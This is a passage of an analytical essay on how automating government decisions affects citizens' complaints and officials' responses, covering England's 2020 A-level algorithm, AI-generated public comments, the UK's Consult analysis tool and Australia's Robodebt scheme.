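People in the programme with more human contact learned to keep quiet. An automated office that reliably corrected its mistakes might therefore encourage more political participation than a caseworker whom people are afraid to annoy. Indiana's call centres would have discouraged participation.

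### How automation hides a shared problem, or exposes it

The calendar-month rule cuts people's payments in different months, depending on their employers' pay cycles. One neighbour may lose money in March and another in August, and each may think there was a mistake in her own claim. Machine learning can make the common cause harder to see. If a program reacts too strongly to any gap in a person's records, one claimant may get a letter about a missing rent receipt and another a letter about a missing payslip, and they won't recognise that they have the same problem.

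Automation also gives officials more people to share the blame with. Michigan's unemployment agency wrote the fraud rules, outside consultants advised it, and a company supplied the software. Indiana and IBM sued each other. Voters who want to punish someone for a wrong decision have to work out who made it, and a minister can blame the contractor, sometimes correctly.

A prejudiced caseworker harms a few hundred clients, while a fault in a national system harms everyone it applies to, sometimes on the same day. The people harmed then share a complaint and a single target for it, as England's school-leavers did in August 2020.

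### The A-level grades

The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which 18-year-olds take at the end of school and which decide university places. To produce grades without exams, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous, and ministers wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, so for larger classes the algorithm ignored the estimates and used only the ranking. It took the grades the school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned them in order of rank.

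Ofqual's algorithm relied on schools' past results, so a brilliant chemistry student at a school that had never had a top grade in the subject was unlikely to get one, even if her teachers ranked her first. For very small classes, schools had too few past results to use, so Ofqual accepted the teachers' estimates. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools.

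Students got their results on Thursday 13 August. Nearly 40% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates. By Sunday students were protesting outside the Department for Education, and on Monday the government gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

Formal appeals played almost no part. Days before the results, ministers had promised that students could appeal using their mock exam grades, but Ofqual published rules for this on the Saturday and withdrew them within hours. The government gave way under heavy pressure from students, parents, its own members of parliament and lawyers preparing court cases. Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme six days earlier, and nobody can say how much that decision or each source of pressure contributed.

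The contrast with Michigan's fraud system shows why one group of people could act together and the other could not.

| | A-level grades | Michigan fraud findings |
|---|---|---|
| When people found out | All on one morning | One at a time, some of them years later |
| What they could compare the decision with | Their teacher's estimate | Often nothing |
| Others in the same position | Their classmates | Strangers |
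| Whom they could blame | A minister and his regulator | Themselves, the agency or its contractors |
| Time until officials turned the system off | 4 days | About 22 months |

Most tax and benefit decisions resemble Michigan's, since they reach people privately and on different dates. The students also had an urgent deadline, because universities were filling their places, and many had parents who knew how to complain effectively.

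Using the teachers' estimates was a crude remedy that raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to 38%. Many students recovered a grade they deserved, but others received one they probably would not have achieved in an exam. The protest was good evidence that the algorithm had treated individuals unfairly, but it gave little information about how to grade them better. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's most senior official lost his job, while the minister, Gavin Williamson, stayed in office for another year.

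### Can people online find each other?

Social media might do for scattered claimants some of what results day did for the students. Dunleavy and Margetts (2026) make the strongest case for this in *'Digital citizen vigilance' makes republican theory real*. People can now post photographs, recordings and scanned letters almost for free, see how many others have the same trouble, and press officials in real time, long before a tribunal could hear a case. Dunleavy and Margetts add that large language models let citizens analyse government documents themselves, which weakens officials' advantage in information and expertise.

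Dunleavy and Margetts's examples include the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and the online reaction to the killing of US citizens by immigration agents in Minneapolis in early 2026. A stranger could understand those events from a video, but an error such as a wrongly averaged wage is much harder to show that way. They concede that constant criticism can make governments timid, that platform owners can bury opinions they dislike, and that almost no empirical work exists on how digital complaints have changed dealings between public managers and the people they serve.

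AI may also make it harder for people with the same problem to find each other. A chatbot can read the benefit rules and tell a part-time worker that the calendar-month rule cut her payment, so she stops blaming herself. But if she had taken her payslips to an advice centre, the adviser might have remembered four similar cases that month and called a journalist. A chatbot usually doesn't connect the people it helps in separate private conversations. No study seems to have measured this effect. A company that runs a popular chatbot could in principle spot such patterns, though it would face privacy objections.

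### More trust and less control

Automation may also change how much influence people believe they have. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of how government might handle tax returns, benefit applications and bail decisions. Each description came in one of five versions, chosen at random.

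In the human version, trained officials did the work slowly and made some mistakes. In the favourable AI version, software did it quickly and cheaply. The other three versions repeated the favourable text and each added a drawback: the state had dismissed the staff who could check the software, nobody could see how it reached its decisions, or people had no practical way to challenge them. In the tax example of this last version, AI also did the first review of any objection, and a citizen had to go to court to reach a human.

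After each description, participants said how much they agreed with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI, or about the same amount.

Compared with the human version, the favourable AI version raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of having lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Reading about any of the drawbacks raised the loss-of-control score much more, to about 5.4, and lowered trust below its level in the human version. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

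Wuttke and colleagues describe a risk of failure by success. Early gains in speed win public support, governments automate more and let experienced staff go, and people notice the drawbacks only once it is hard to go back.

The most interesting finding is that trust and control can move in opposite directions. The favourable version is the fairer test, because the others were worded to favour human officials. In the tax example about challenging decisions, participants read that "an anonymous machine" made the important decisions, and then answered a question about anonymous forces. No version described human officials whom nobody could check or challenge, so the experiment can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of unaccountable government. The favourable version is also flawed because it compared slow officials with fast software, and faster officials might have raised trust just as much.

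The study didn't ask what people would do about their loss of control. Soss's research on clients suggests that people who think speaking up is useless will keep quiet, and greater trust in government gives them less reason to try. But the participants who read about a drawback did form a political demand for less AI. They needed a paragraph of explanation to do so, which someone would have to provide outside an experiment.

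### Consultations filled with text

In early 2025, before deciding on its energy plan for 2040, Japan's government asked for public comments and received 41,421, a record for that plan according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Cabinet approves 7th Strategic Energy Plan*. Masaki (2025), in *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題* (The Mass Comment Problem in American Rulemaking), cites newspaper reports that campaigners had shared texts on social media, some of them written with AI, and that people competed to send the most comments or to get a receipt with a round number. The government responded by making receipt numbers random and telling ministries that they could publish rounded totals.

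According to a Sankei News report, relayed in online notes from February 2025, the ministry found that 46 people had each sent at least ten comments, mostly against nuclear power, and believed they had used AI. Together they sent 3,940 comments, under a tenth of the total. The number of people involved is hard to infer from the total. Everyone else sent between one and nine comments, so the other 37,481 comments could have come from as many as 37,481 people or as few as 4,165.

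Japan's rules tell officials to weigh the content of comments, not the number of copies they receive. Masaki agrees with the principle but wants governments to keep publishing totals, partly because they indicate something about public opinion even when a campaign has inflated them. Similarly, a US bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but not the Senate, would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment if they also stated how many copies had arrived.

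Mass comments are older than generative AI. When the US communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received some 22 million comments, only 6% of which were unique. Some used the names of Elvis Presley and Adolf Hitler. Software can easily group identical comments, and the main change with AI is that every comment can now be worded differently.

The best-known case of alleged AI comments is a dispute over gas heaters in Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas heaters and pushed manufacturers towards electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules, while most of its agenda items draw fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the messages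 to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. The consultant who hired CiviClick has a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

Nobody has confirmed that AI wrote the messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied it but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. There is better evidence that some messages were false. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Staff also contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

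Three out of five is too small a sample to conclude much from. If the five were a random selection, the true share of false messages could be from about 15% to 95%. People who had never written to the agency may also have been more or less likely to answer. At that response rate, the staff would have had to contact about 3,400 people to hear from 100.

Even if all the messages were false, they may not have decided the vote. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost. According to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local officials asked for a formal investigation. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not sent comments that regulators received in their names.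 Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) reports that regulators there have since recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters, and that a group accused of using AI against those rules claimed victory.

New Mexico's attorney general went further than the Californian agencies and analysed every comment on an air-quality permit for a large data centre. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports that at least 10,000 of the 17,419 comments were the same letter in favour, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, mostly against, came from 17 addresses. If these two groups don't overlap, only about one comment in seven falls outside them. Some residents said their names had appeared on supportive letters after canvassers approached them.

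The address counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a campaign group's website may pass on thousands of sincere comments from one address, and a false comment can come from a unique address. The attorney general did not mention AI or accuse anyone of acting intentionally. He concluded that the flagged comments could not be used to measure public opinion until someone verified them. The environment department had already changed its comment portal, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

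### Letters to legislators

Contacting an elected representative is a more direct way to reach someone who fears losing office. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell letters written by people from letters written by a machine. They sent about 32,000 emails, each seemingly from a concerned citizen, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students had written some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early large language model, had written the others. Legislators replied to the AI letters almost as often. The gap was about two percentage points overall and was not significant on three of the six policy issues.

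That result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better than GPT-3. The experiment also measured replies rather than changes of mind, and legislators' staff may answer every email with a standard paragraph. Still, it showed that even before ChatGPT, legislators' offices could not rely on bad prose to expose a false letter.

Replying to emails can expose a campaign that sends them in other people's names. Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign. An office that asks for a postal address and phones a few senders will catch false names, but it won't detect a real constituent who agreed to a campaign's letter without reading it.

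### What the number of messages still measures

The volume of messages has never been a good measure of how strongly the public feels, as the 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality in 2017 suggest. A large number mostly meant that somebody had organised a campaign. That was informative because organising took money and volunteers, but AI reduces the need for both.

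If one person sends ninety comments, an agency can count people instead of messages. If a campaign submits comments under other people's names, the agency can ask each named sender to confirm by email or telephone when the comment arrives, because few will answer months later. If a person uses a chatbot to express her own opinion, the agency does not need to do anything, because she still counts as one person. However, it can no longer treat the effort of writing as a sign of strong feeling. Attending a meeting still takes effort, which may be why the 250 people who joined the one in California deserve more attention than the 20,000 emails.

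Masaki warns that requiring strict identity checks, such as asking for Japan's national ID number, would undermine a process meant to be open to everyone and would be awkward for organisations and foreign residents.

Identifying an error takes far fewer messages than measuring opinion. One letter from a worker paid every four weeks, with two payslips attached, is enough to show that the calendar-month rule goes wrong, and 20,000 copies would add no evidence. But a minister who knows about the fault may not act until enough voters care. The number of messages matters most for errors that save the government money. False messages also do the most damage in these cases, because they give officials a reason to doubt the real ones.

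### What elections still convey

AI can multiply letters but not votes, because each person has only one vote and polling staff check who is entitled to cast it. However, a vote, like leaving a service, shows that people are unhappy but not why, and it combines their views on the calendar-month rule with their views on taxes, war and the candidate's personality.

Most groups of captive users are also too small to have much political influence. If a software fault harms 20,000 people spread evenly across Britain's 650 constituencies, it affects about 31 in each, and almost no member of parliament would worry about so few. Those people may also be less likely to vote than their neighbours, if Soss is right that bad treatment by a welfare office discourages people from taking part in politics. A-level students and their parents, by contrast, were numerous in every constituency in England and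 had all heard the same news.

Indiana Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the IBM welfare contract, ran for a second term in November 2008, while the new system was failing and about six months after the last wave of its rollout. He won with 58% of the vote. He cancelled the contract a year later, when term limits already prevented him from running again, so fear of losing his own office can't explain the decision. Legislators from his own party had been pressing him about the system on behalf of constituents who had brought them their cases.

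## What is lost and gained when machines replace the staff who listened

People raise many problems without filing an appeal or formal complaint or writing to a politician. The part-time worker whose payment shrank under the calendar-month rule might once have told a clerk at her local office. The clerk could have explained the rule, quietly entered the second wage under the following month, mentioned the problem to a manager, or sent her away. None of this would have appeared in appeal counts. If officials used to find many errors through such conversations, automation can remove a source of correction without changing the number of appeals.

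### Where the clerk's judgement goes

The standard account of such staff is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many clients, too little time and rules that are often vague or contradictory, so they have to decide whom to help first, how much evidence to ask for and when to bend the rules. Those decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually experience. Scholars call the freedom to make them discretion.

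In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how discretion shifts as computers take over administrative work, using student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and handles the file. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still deals with the citizen but enters the answers into a program that structures the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public. Choices that caseworkers used to make one at a time pass to system designers, who make them once for everybody. For example, the designer of a benefit calculation has to choose whether to count wages in the month they are paid or the month they are earned. That choice settles thousands of cases, and the designer can make it without meeting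 any of the people affected.

Other scholars think that digital tools can strengthen frontline staff by giving them better information and taking over routine work. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, review both sides and conclude that AI moves discretion between levels of an institution, with results that depend on the task. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a program flags possible irregularities in public contracts, but civil servants still decide what to make of each alert, whereas the Michigan staff who took calls about fraud debts had no discretion. For a caller, whether anyone she can reach has discretion matters more than how much the institution has overall.

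### What staff put right, and what they hid

Caseworkers knew things that no form asked about, so an agency that has replaced them has fewer people who can notice problems. A clerk in a town whose largest employer pays every four weeks would probably recognise the calendar-month problem after a few claimants. Staff also argued with their superiors and sometimes won, as they did over Michigan's automatic fraud decisions, although Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years despite warnings from staff inside it.

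Human staff did not always listen to claimants or treat them fairly. Lipsky described staff who coped with their workload by making people wait and telling them little. A clerk who can bend a rule for one claimant can also enforce it against another they dislike. For decades, welfare officials in the American South used their right to judge whether a home was "suitable" to refuse aid to Black mothers. Many of the cash-aid claimants whom Soss interviewed kept quiet because they feared their caseworkers. Clerks who break a rule to help someone also have a good reason not to tell a manager.

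Informal repair can therefore hide the fault that it repairs. Suppose the calendar-month rule affects 1,000 people, five in each of 200 local offices. If every clerk quietly fixes the five cases, nobody loses money, nobody appeals, and headquarters never learns that the rule is absurd. If half the clerks refuse, 500 people lose money only because of where they live. If software applies the rule, all 1,000 lose money, but the fault can be easier to find, because some of them will appeal and the appeals will all concern one program.

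Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An agency that builds a program from such records can copy the decisions without knowing which were favours or unofficial corrections.

### Complaints that nobody adds up

A fault in a program becomes easier to find only if somebody compares the cases. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined whether this happens in an unnamed Dutch city. Caseworkers there use Avola, a program that applies the legal rules on who may receive welfare benefits, but they make the final decision themselves. The city lists Avola in its algorithm register, a public catalogue of the software it uses. The researchers interviewed city staff, then asked two of those staff, along with two people from the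 ombudsman's office and two from campaigning organisations, to draw everything that surrounds the program, including the routes for complaints.

The city passes each complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible. That is sensible if the caseworker made the mistake, but if Avola made it, she may be the person least able to tell whether it has happened in other cases. The city did not track error rates, and its assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Incident reports go to the company that built Avola, but a participant from one of the campaigning organisations could not tell whether they concerned people's cases or technical faults.

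De Troya and colleagues conclude that the city may handle complaints one at a time and never combine them, so nobody would see a pattern or ask for a change to the rules. They inferred this from documents and interviews rather than observing it, and the study had only eight participants, none of them a claimant or a caseworker. Still, the arrangement they describe is ordinary, and it would produce an accountability sink even if nobody intended to ignore a complaint.

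The city may already have better evidence of Avola's errors than complaints. Quality-assurance staff check whether caseworkers had good grounds for departing from the program's recommendation. Each justified departure signals an error and comes with an explanation, and counting departures by rule would not require AI. But the check also gives busy caseworkers a reason to agree with the program. One member of the ombudsman's staff called the meeting between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map.

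### What a transcript records

Chatbots and automated phone lines can keep a fuller record than a clerk who types two lines after each conversation. The record includes people who gave up halfway, and a program can search all of it. If 1,000 callers mention being paid every four weeks, an agency could find them in an afternoon, wherever they live, which no caseworker could have done.

Some agencies already learn from such records. A chatbot used by Norwegian municipalities passes residents' questions back to the council, which can see what people want to know and cannot find. This should help councils improve their websites, but it helps less with wrong decisions, because a log of questions does not show whether the answer was correct or whether the person got her money. If a claimant asks when her next payment is due and receives the right date, the log will not show that the payment will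 be too small, which a good clerk might have discovered by asking why she wanted to know.

AI can also pick up complaints that people never sent to an institution, such as Reddit posts about work and money. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) tested whether a language model could extract public concerns about AI and the economy from Reddit. The model recovered 16 of the 22 themes in authoritative reports on the subject, and it found discussions among Uber drivers and students that surveys might overlook. The six themes it missed included mental health at work and the fairness of AI hiring tools. Some people will object to officials reading their posts, and someone who was afraid to annoy her caseworker may be no happier about a permanent transcript.

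### How accurately AI reads public responses

The best tests of how well AI reads what citizens write come from consultations, where the UK government uses a tool called Consult. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult reads the answers to a question and proposes themes, officials edit them, and a language model then labels each answer with the themes it contains. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

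Evaluators score such tools with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer, and the tool assigns only A. The tool's precision is 1 because every theme it assigned was right, and its recall is 0.5 because it found one of the two themes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × (1 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The evaluators average this score over all the answers.

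*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first live trial of Consult, in a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. The Incubator is the government team that built Consult, so it was evaluating its own tool, though it has published its methods and code.

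| Consultation | Consult against a reviewer | Two reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The design of the test nearly guarantees the result in the last row, where Consult appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Reviewers saw Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with, instead of labelling the answers from scratch. When two reviewers change different labels, each ends up closer to Consult's labels than to the other's. Reviewers left Consult's labels alone in 73% of answers. If two reviewers did this independently, both would leave about 53% alone (0.73²), and they would match on those plus any they changed in the same way. The actual match between two reviewers was 65%. Consult could therefore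 beat the human benchmark without being more accurate than either reviewer.

The water figures have a similar weakness. The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But matching at least one of two groups is easier than matching one particular group.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a cleaner test of a different tool, in which researchers analysed 11 questions without seeing the tool's output. CAT's labels scored 0.75 against theirs, compared with 0.93 in live use, where staff corrected CAT's labels. The two tests used different consultations, so seeing the tool's answer first may not explain the whole gap. On the questions where the comparison was possible, CAT agreed with the department's analysts about as well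 as they agreed with each other, or better.

These tools seem roughly as good as people at labelling common opinions, and they have the clear advantage of reading every response. Human analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, often 100 to 200 responses, and in large consultations they sometimes label only a sample too.

### Rare and badly expressed grievances

A single letter can be enough to expose an error, so how these tools handle rare answers matters more here than how they rank common ones. The Scottish trial gives some idea of how Consult handles answers that do not fit its list of reasons. The tool could label an answer "Other", if it gave a reason missing from the list, or "No Reason Given". The results for the two labels were very different.

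| Label | Times Consult used it | Times reviewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 47 | 793 |
| No Reason Given | 1,086 | 723 |

In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were replacing "No Reason Given". In these roughly 240 answers, the tool had apparently missed a reason that was given. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or marked general hostility, and reviewers later felt that most of the missing reasons had been on Consult's original list before they shortened it. Makinson and colleagues still conclude that the tool was not effective at spotting missing themes. A complaint-sorting program with fixed categories could fail in the same way, because a fault that nobody has identified yet will not have a category.

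The disability benefits trial did not repeat the test, because Consult had no "None of the above" option. Reviewers had one and used it for 4.5% of answers. The Incubator took this as reassurance that the list had covered every common theme, which is reasonable for ranking opinions. But 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in that phase is about 3,200, and any answer describing an unknown fault in the benefits system would be among them. The Incubator also left themes below 5% out of its check on rankings, which would exclude complaints about a fault like the calendar-month rule, since they would never reach that share.

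CAT tries to deal with this by extracting "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that matter for policy, as well as the main themes. In live pilots it found 90% of the golden insights on the final list, but reviewers made that list by looking over CAT's own suggestions and reading a random sample of responses. If five people out of 10,000 raise a problem, a random sample of 200 has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them, so reviewers could hardly have noticed most of the rare points that CAT missed.

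Summaries may lose more than labels do. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Each person also said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. A separate program, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, again from 0 to 1. With every model, scores were lower for people who thought they were in the minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, while randomly chosen groups differed by 0.002 at most. The scoring program matched human ratings only moderately, and newer models may do better. The explanation is that these people often wrote with less confidence, using phrases such as "I'm not sure", which is worrying because a claimant who suspects an error but cannot prove it writes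 in much the same way.

AI analysis may also scatter remarks about power. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compared human and AI analyses of what a vulnerable group said about a robot. The two mostly agreed, but the AI spread the remarks that human analysts had grouped as "power dynamics" across three themes. This is a single small comparison on another subject, but many complaints about welfare offices are about power.

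The evidence on poor English is more limited. The Department for Transport found no systematic difference in CAT's accuracy between demographic groups, and the Incubator found none between disabled and other respondents. Neither result shows what happens to confused letters, because people in every group write them. Members of the public told the department they worried about this, but said human analysts might do no better.

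Officials could catch some of these losses by reading a sample of the answers that Consult labels "No Reason Given". Reviewers removed at least 363 of these 1,086 labels (1,086 − 723), so an official who read a random 100 of the answers would have found about 33 that gave a reason. The UK government has said that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they will still review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. Reading such a sample would be a better use of the time saved than rereading answers that fit the themes.

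### When AI writes the complaint and AI reads it

Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, studied how officials react when AI rewrites citizens' messages to them. They had a language model rewrite real messages from a Chinese government message board, with instructions to soften emotional or accusatory language. Each of 214 civil servants then rated three original and three rewritten messages on five-point scales.

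The civil servants rated the rewritten messages slightly clearer (by 0.15 points) and much more polite (by 0.52). Zhang and Nie had expected them also to seem less urgent and less in need of an empathetic reply. Those ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.11, small enough to be chance. For complaints alone, the rated need for empathy fell from 3.50 to 3.24. I would give that figure little weight, because it rests on four complaints and the paper reports the same strong statistical significance for a change from 3.89 to 3.91 elsewhere.

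In the other half of the experiment, Zhang and Nie had the model polish officials' replies without changing their decisions. The 220 citizens who read the polished replies felt more heard (by 0.24 points) and more trusting (by 0.27) than when they read the originals. If both sides use AI, complaints and replies may both become more courteous while the same fault continues to cut payments.

Civil servants can still look past a polite tone to the facts. When a program also reads the letters, an unusual fact can be lost twice, once when the citizen's chatbot writes the letter and again when the agency's program reads it. Suppose the chatbot mentions that a claimant is paid every four weeks in 80% of letters, and the agency's program picks this out of 75% of those. The fact then reaches an official in 60% of cases, and the two programs may well fail on the same letters, because both handle common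 problems better than unusual ones. People will also start writing to suit the program. If it decides which complaints officials see first, credit repair firms and campaigners will soon learn which phrases move a letter up the queue, while claimants who write their own letters will not.

Two programs could also handle a complaint better than a clerk reading a letter. The citizen's program could send her pay dates in a fixed format, and the agency's program could compare them with its wage records and list everyone else on the same pay cycle. One complaint could then lead to a correction for everyone affected within minutes, if the agency had planned to accept pay dates and someone with authority over the rule received the list.

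An agency can find out which of these it has built by taking old complaints that led to a rule change, having several chatbots rewrite them, mixing them into an ordinary week's post, and counting how many reach a person who could change the rule.

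## Complaints that were made and ignored: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Australia and the Netherlands, people whom the state wrongly accused of owing it money complained, and some of their complaints reached the officials in charge, but both governments carried on for years. The two cases therefore test the third premise, that officials do not hear the feedback people still give, or do not act on it. They can show how this happens but not how often, because an agency that fixed its rule after the first few complaints would not have caused a scandal.

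### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes the overview of its findings. Software compared the earnings claimants had declared each fortnight with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If the two differed and the claimant did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit, although the law based these benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

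Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns nothing while claiming, reports this correctly and receives the full $550. The tax office has $26,000 on record for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100. The software calculates that the agency overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all. A 10% penalty raises the debt to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

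Michigan's agency made the same mistake when it spread a quarter's wages over 13 weeks. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, notes on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted staff to look at a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, the employer. The new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years the system covered, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate and 43 weeks at the new one.

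Claimants now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some people confirmed their annual income online because the total was correct, with no warning that the software would average it and bill them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

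Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives a final total of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney, a retired law professor, ruled against the scheme while serving on a tribunal, so he is hardly neutral, but these totals draw on the commission's report.

### The warnings before and after the launch

Officials knew about the problem before any claimant did. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November 2014 email in which a manager at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, called the proposal flawed. The department's lawyers also doubted that averaging was consistent with the law. A summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet adds that Human Services had compared averaged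 debts with those staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. The proposal sent to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

After the full system started in September 2016, so many claimants complained that they strained the department's complaint system. By December, newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts, some of which people had first heard about from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, that averaging was producing inaccurate debts, and its letter contained nearly everything he needed to find the fault.

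Staff also complained about the system. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes a long-serving employee who contacted a journalist in January 2017. The employee said the system counted some income twice and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence the claimant had already supplied. Tudge dictated a reply for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, but it did not address the incorrect debts.

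Tudge had staff carry out a manual step before the software calculated an averaged debt, and he improved the website. But he kept averaging and the rule that claimants had to disprove the debt. This fits the earlier guess that agencies correct embarrassing errors more readily than profitable ones. The broken website annoyed users, while averaging produced most of the debts from which the government had promised savings.

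The government also made complaining riskier. Tudge's office used information about individual claimants to answer their criticisms in the press, which the commission called an abuse of power. Some people with these debts died by suicide. The commission found that these deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases, but that neither department then examined how it was raising debts.

### The Ombudsman's report

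The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and asked the Department of Social Services about the scheme's legality. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, they sent it with an untrue explanation that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. They also supplied new advice, written by one of the same lawyers, which allowed averaging as a "last resort" but cited no law to support this.

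In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many practical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. He had relied heavily on an assurance in a letter from the head of Social Services, who had not checked whether it was true. Ministers then cited the report whenever anyone questioned the scheme, in effect repeating their own department's unchecked assurance with the Ombudsman's authority behind it.

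The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a former deputy head of Social Services had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It also found that another official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues who were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and it cleared the other four people investigated. The Commission referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

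Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. Carney notes that the royal commission found a culture of "keeping in with government" in the office, which left its strong powers unused. In 2019 the Ombudsman removed doubts about the scheme's legality from a new draft report after the head of Human Services objected.

### The tribunal rulings

Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but only after an internal review. They also needed a formal decision to appeal against, and Carney says the department deliberately delayed or avoided making one. He estimates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Nobody knows how many people gave up after an internal review, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its files.

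The tribunal nonetheless identified the fault early. In 2016 it was setting aside debts calculated from averaged income, and on 8 March 2017 Carney, then a member, ruled that such averages were not enough to prove a debt. He ruled the same way four more times that year.

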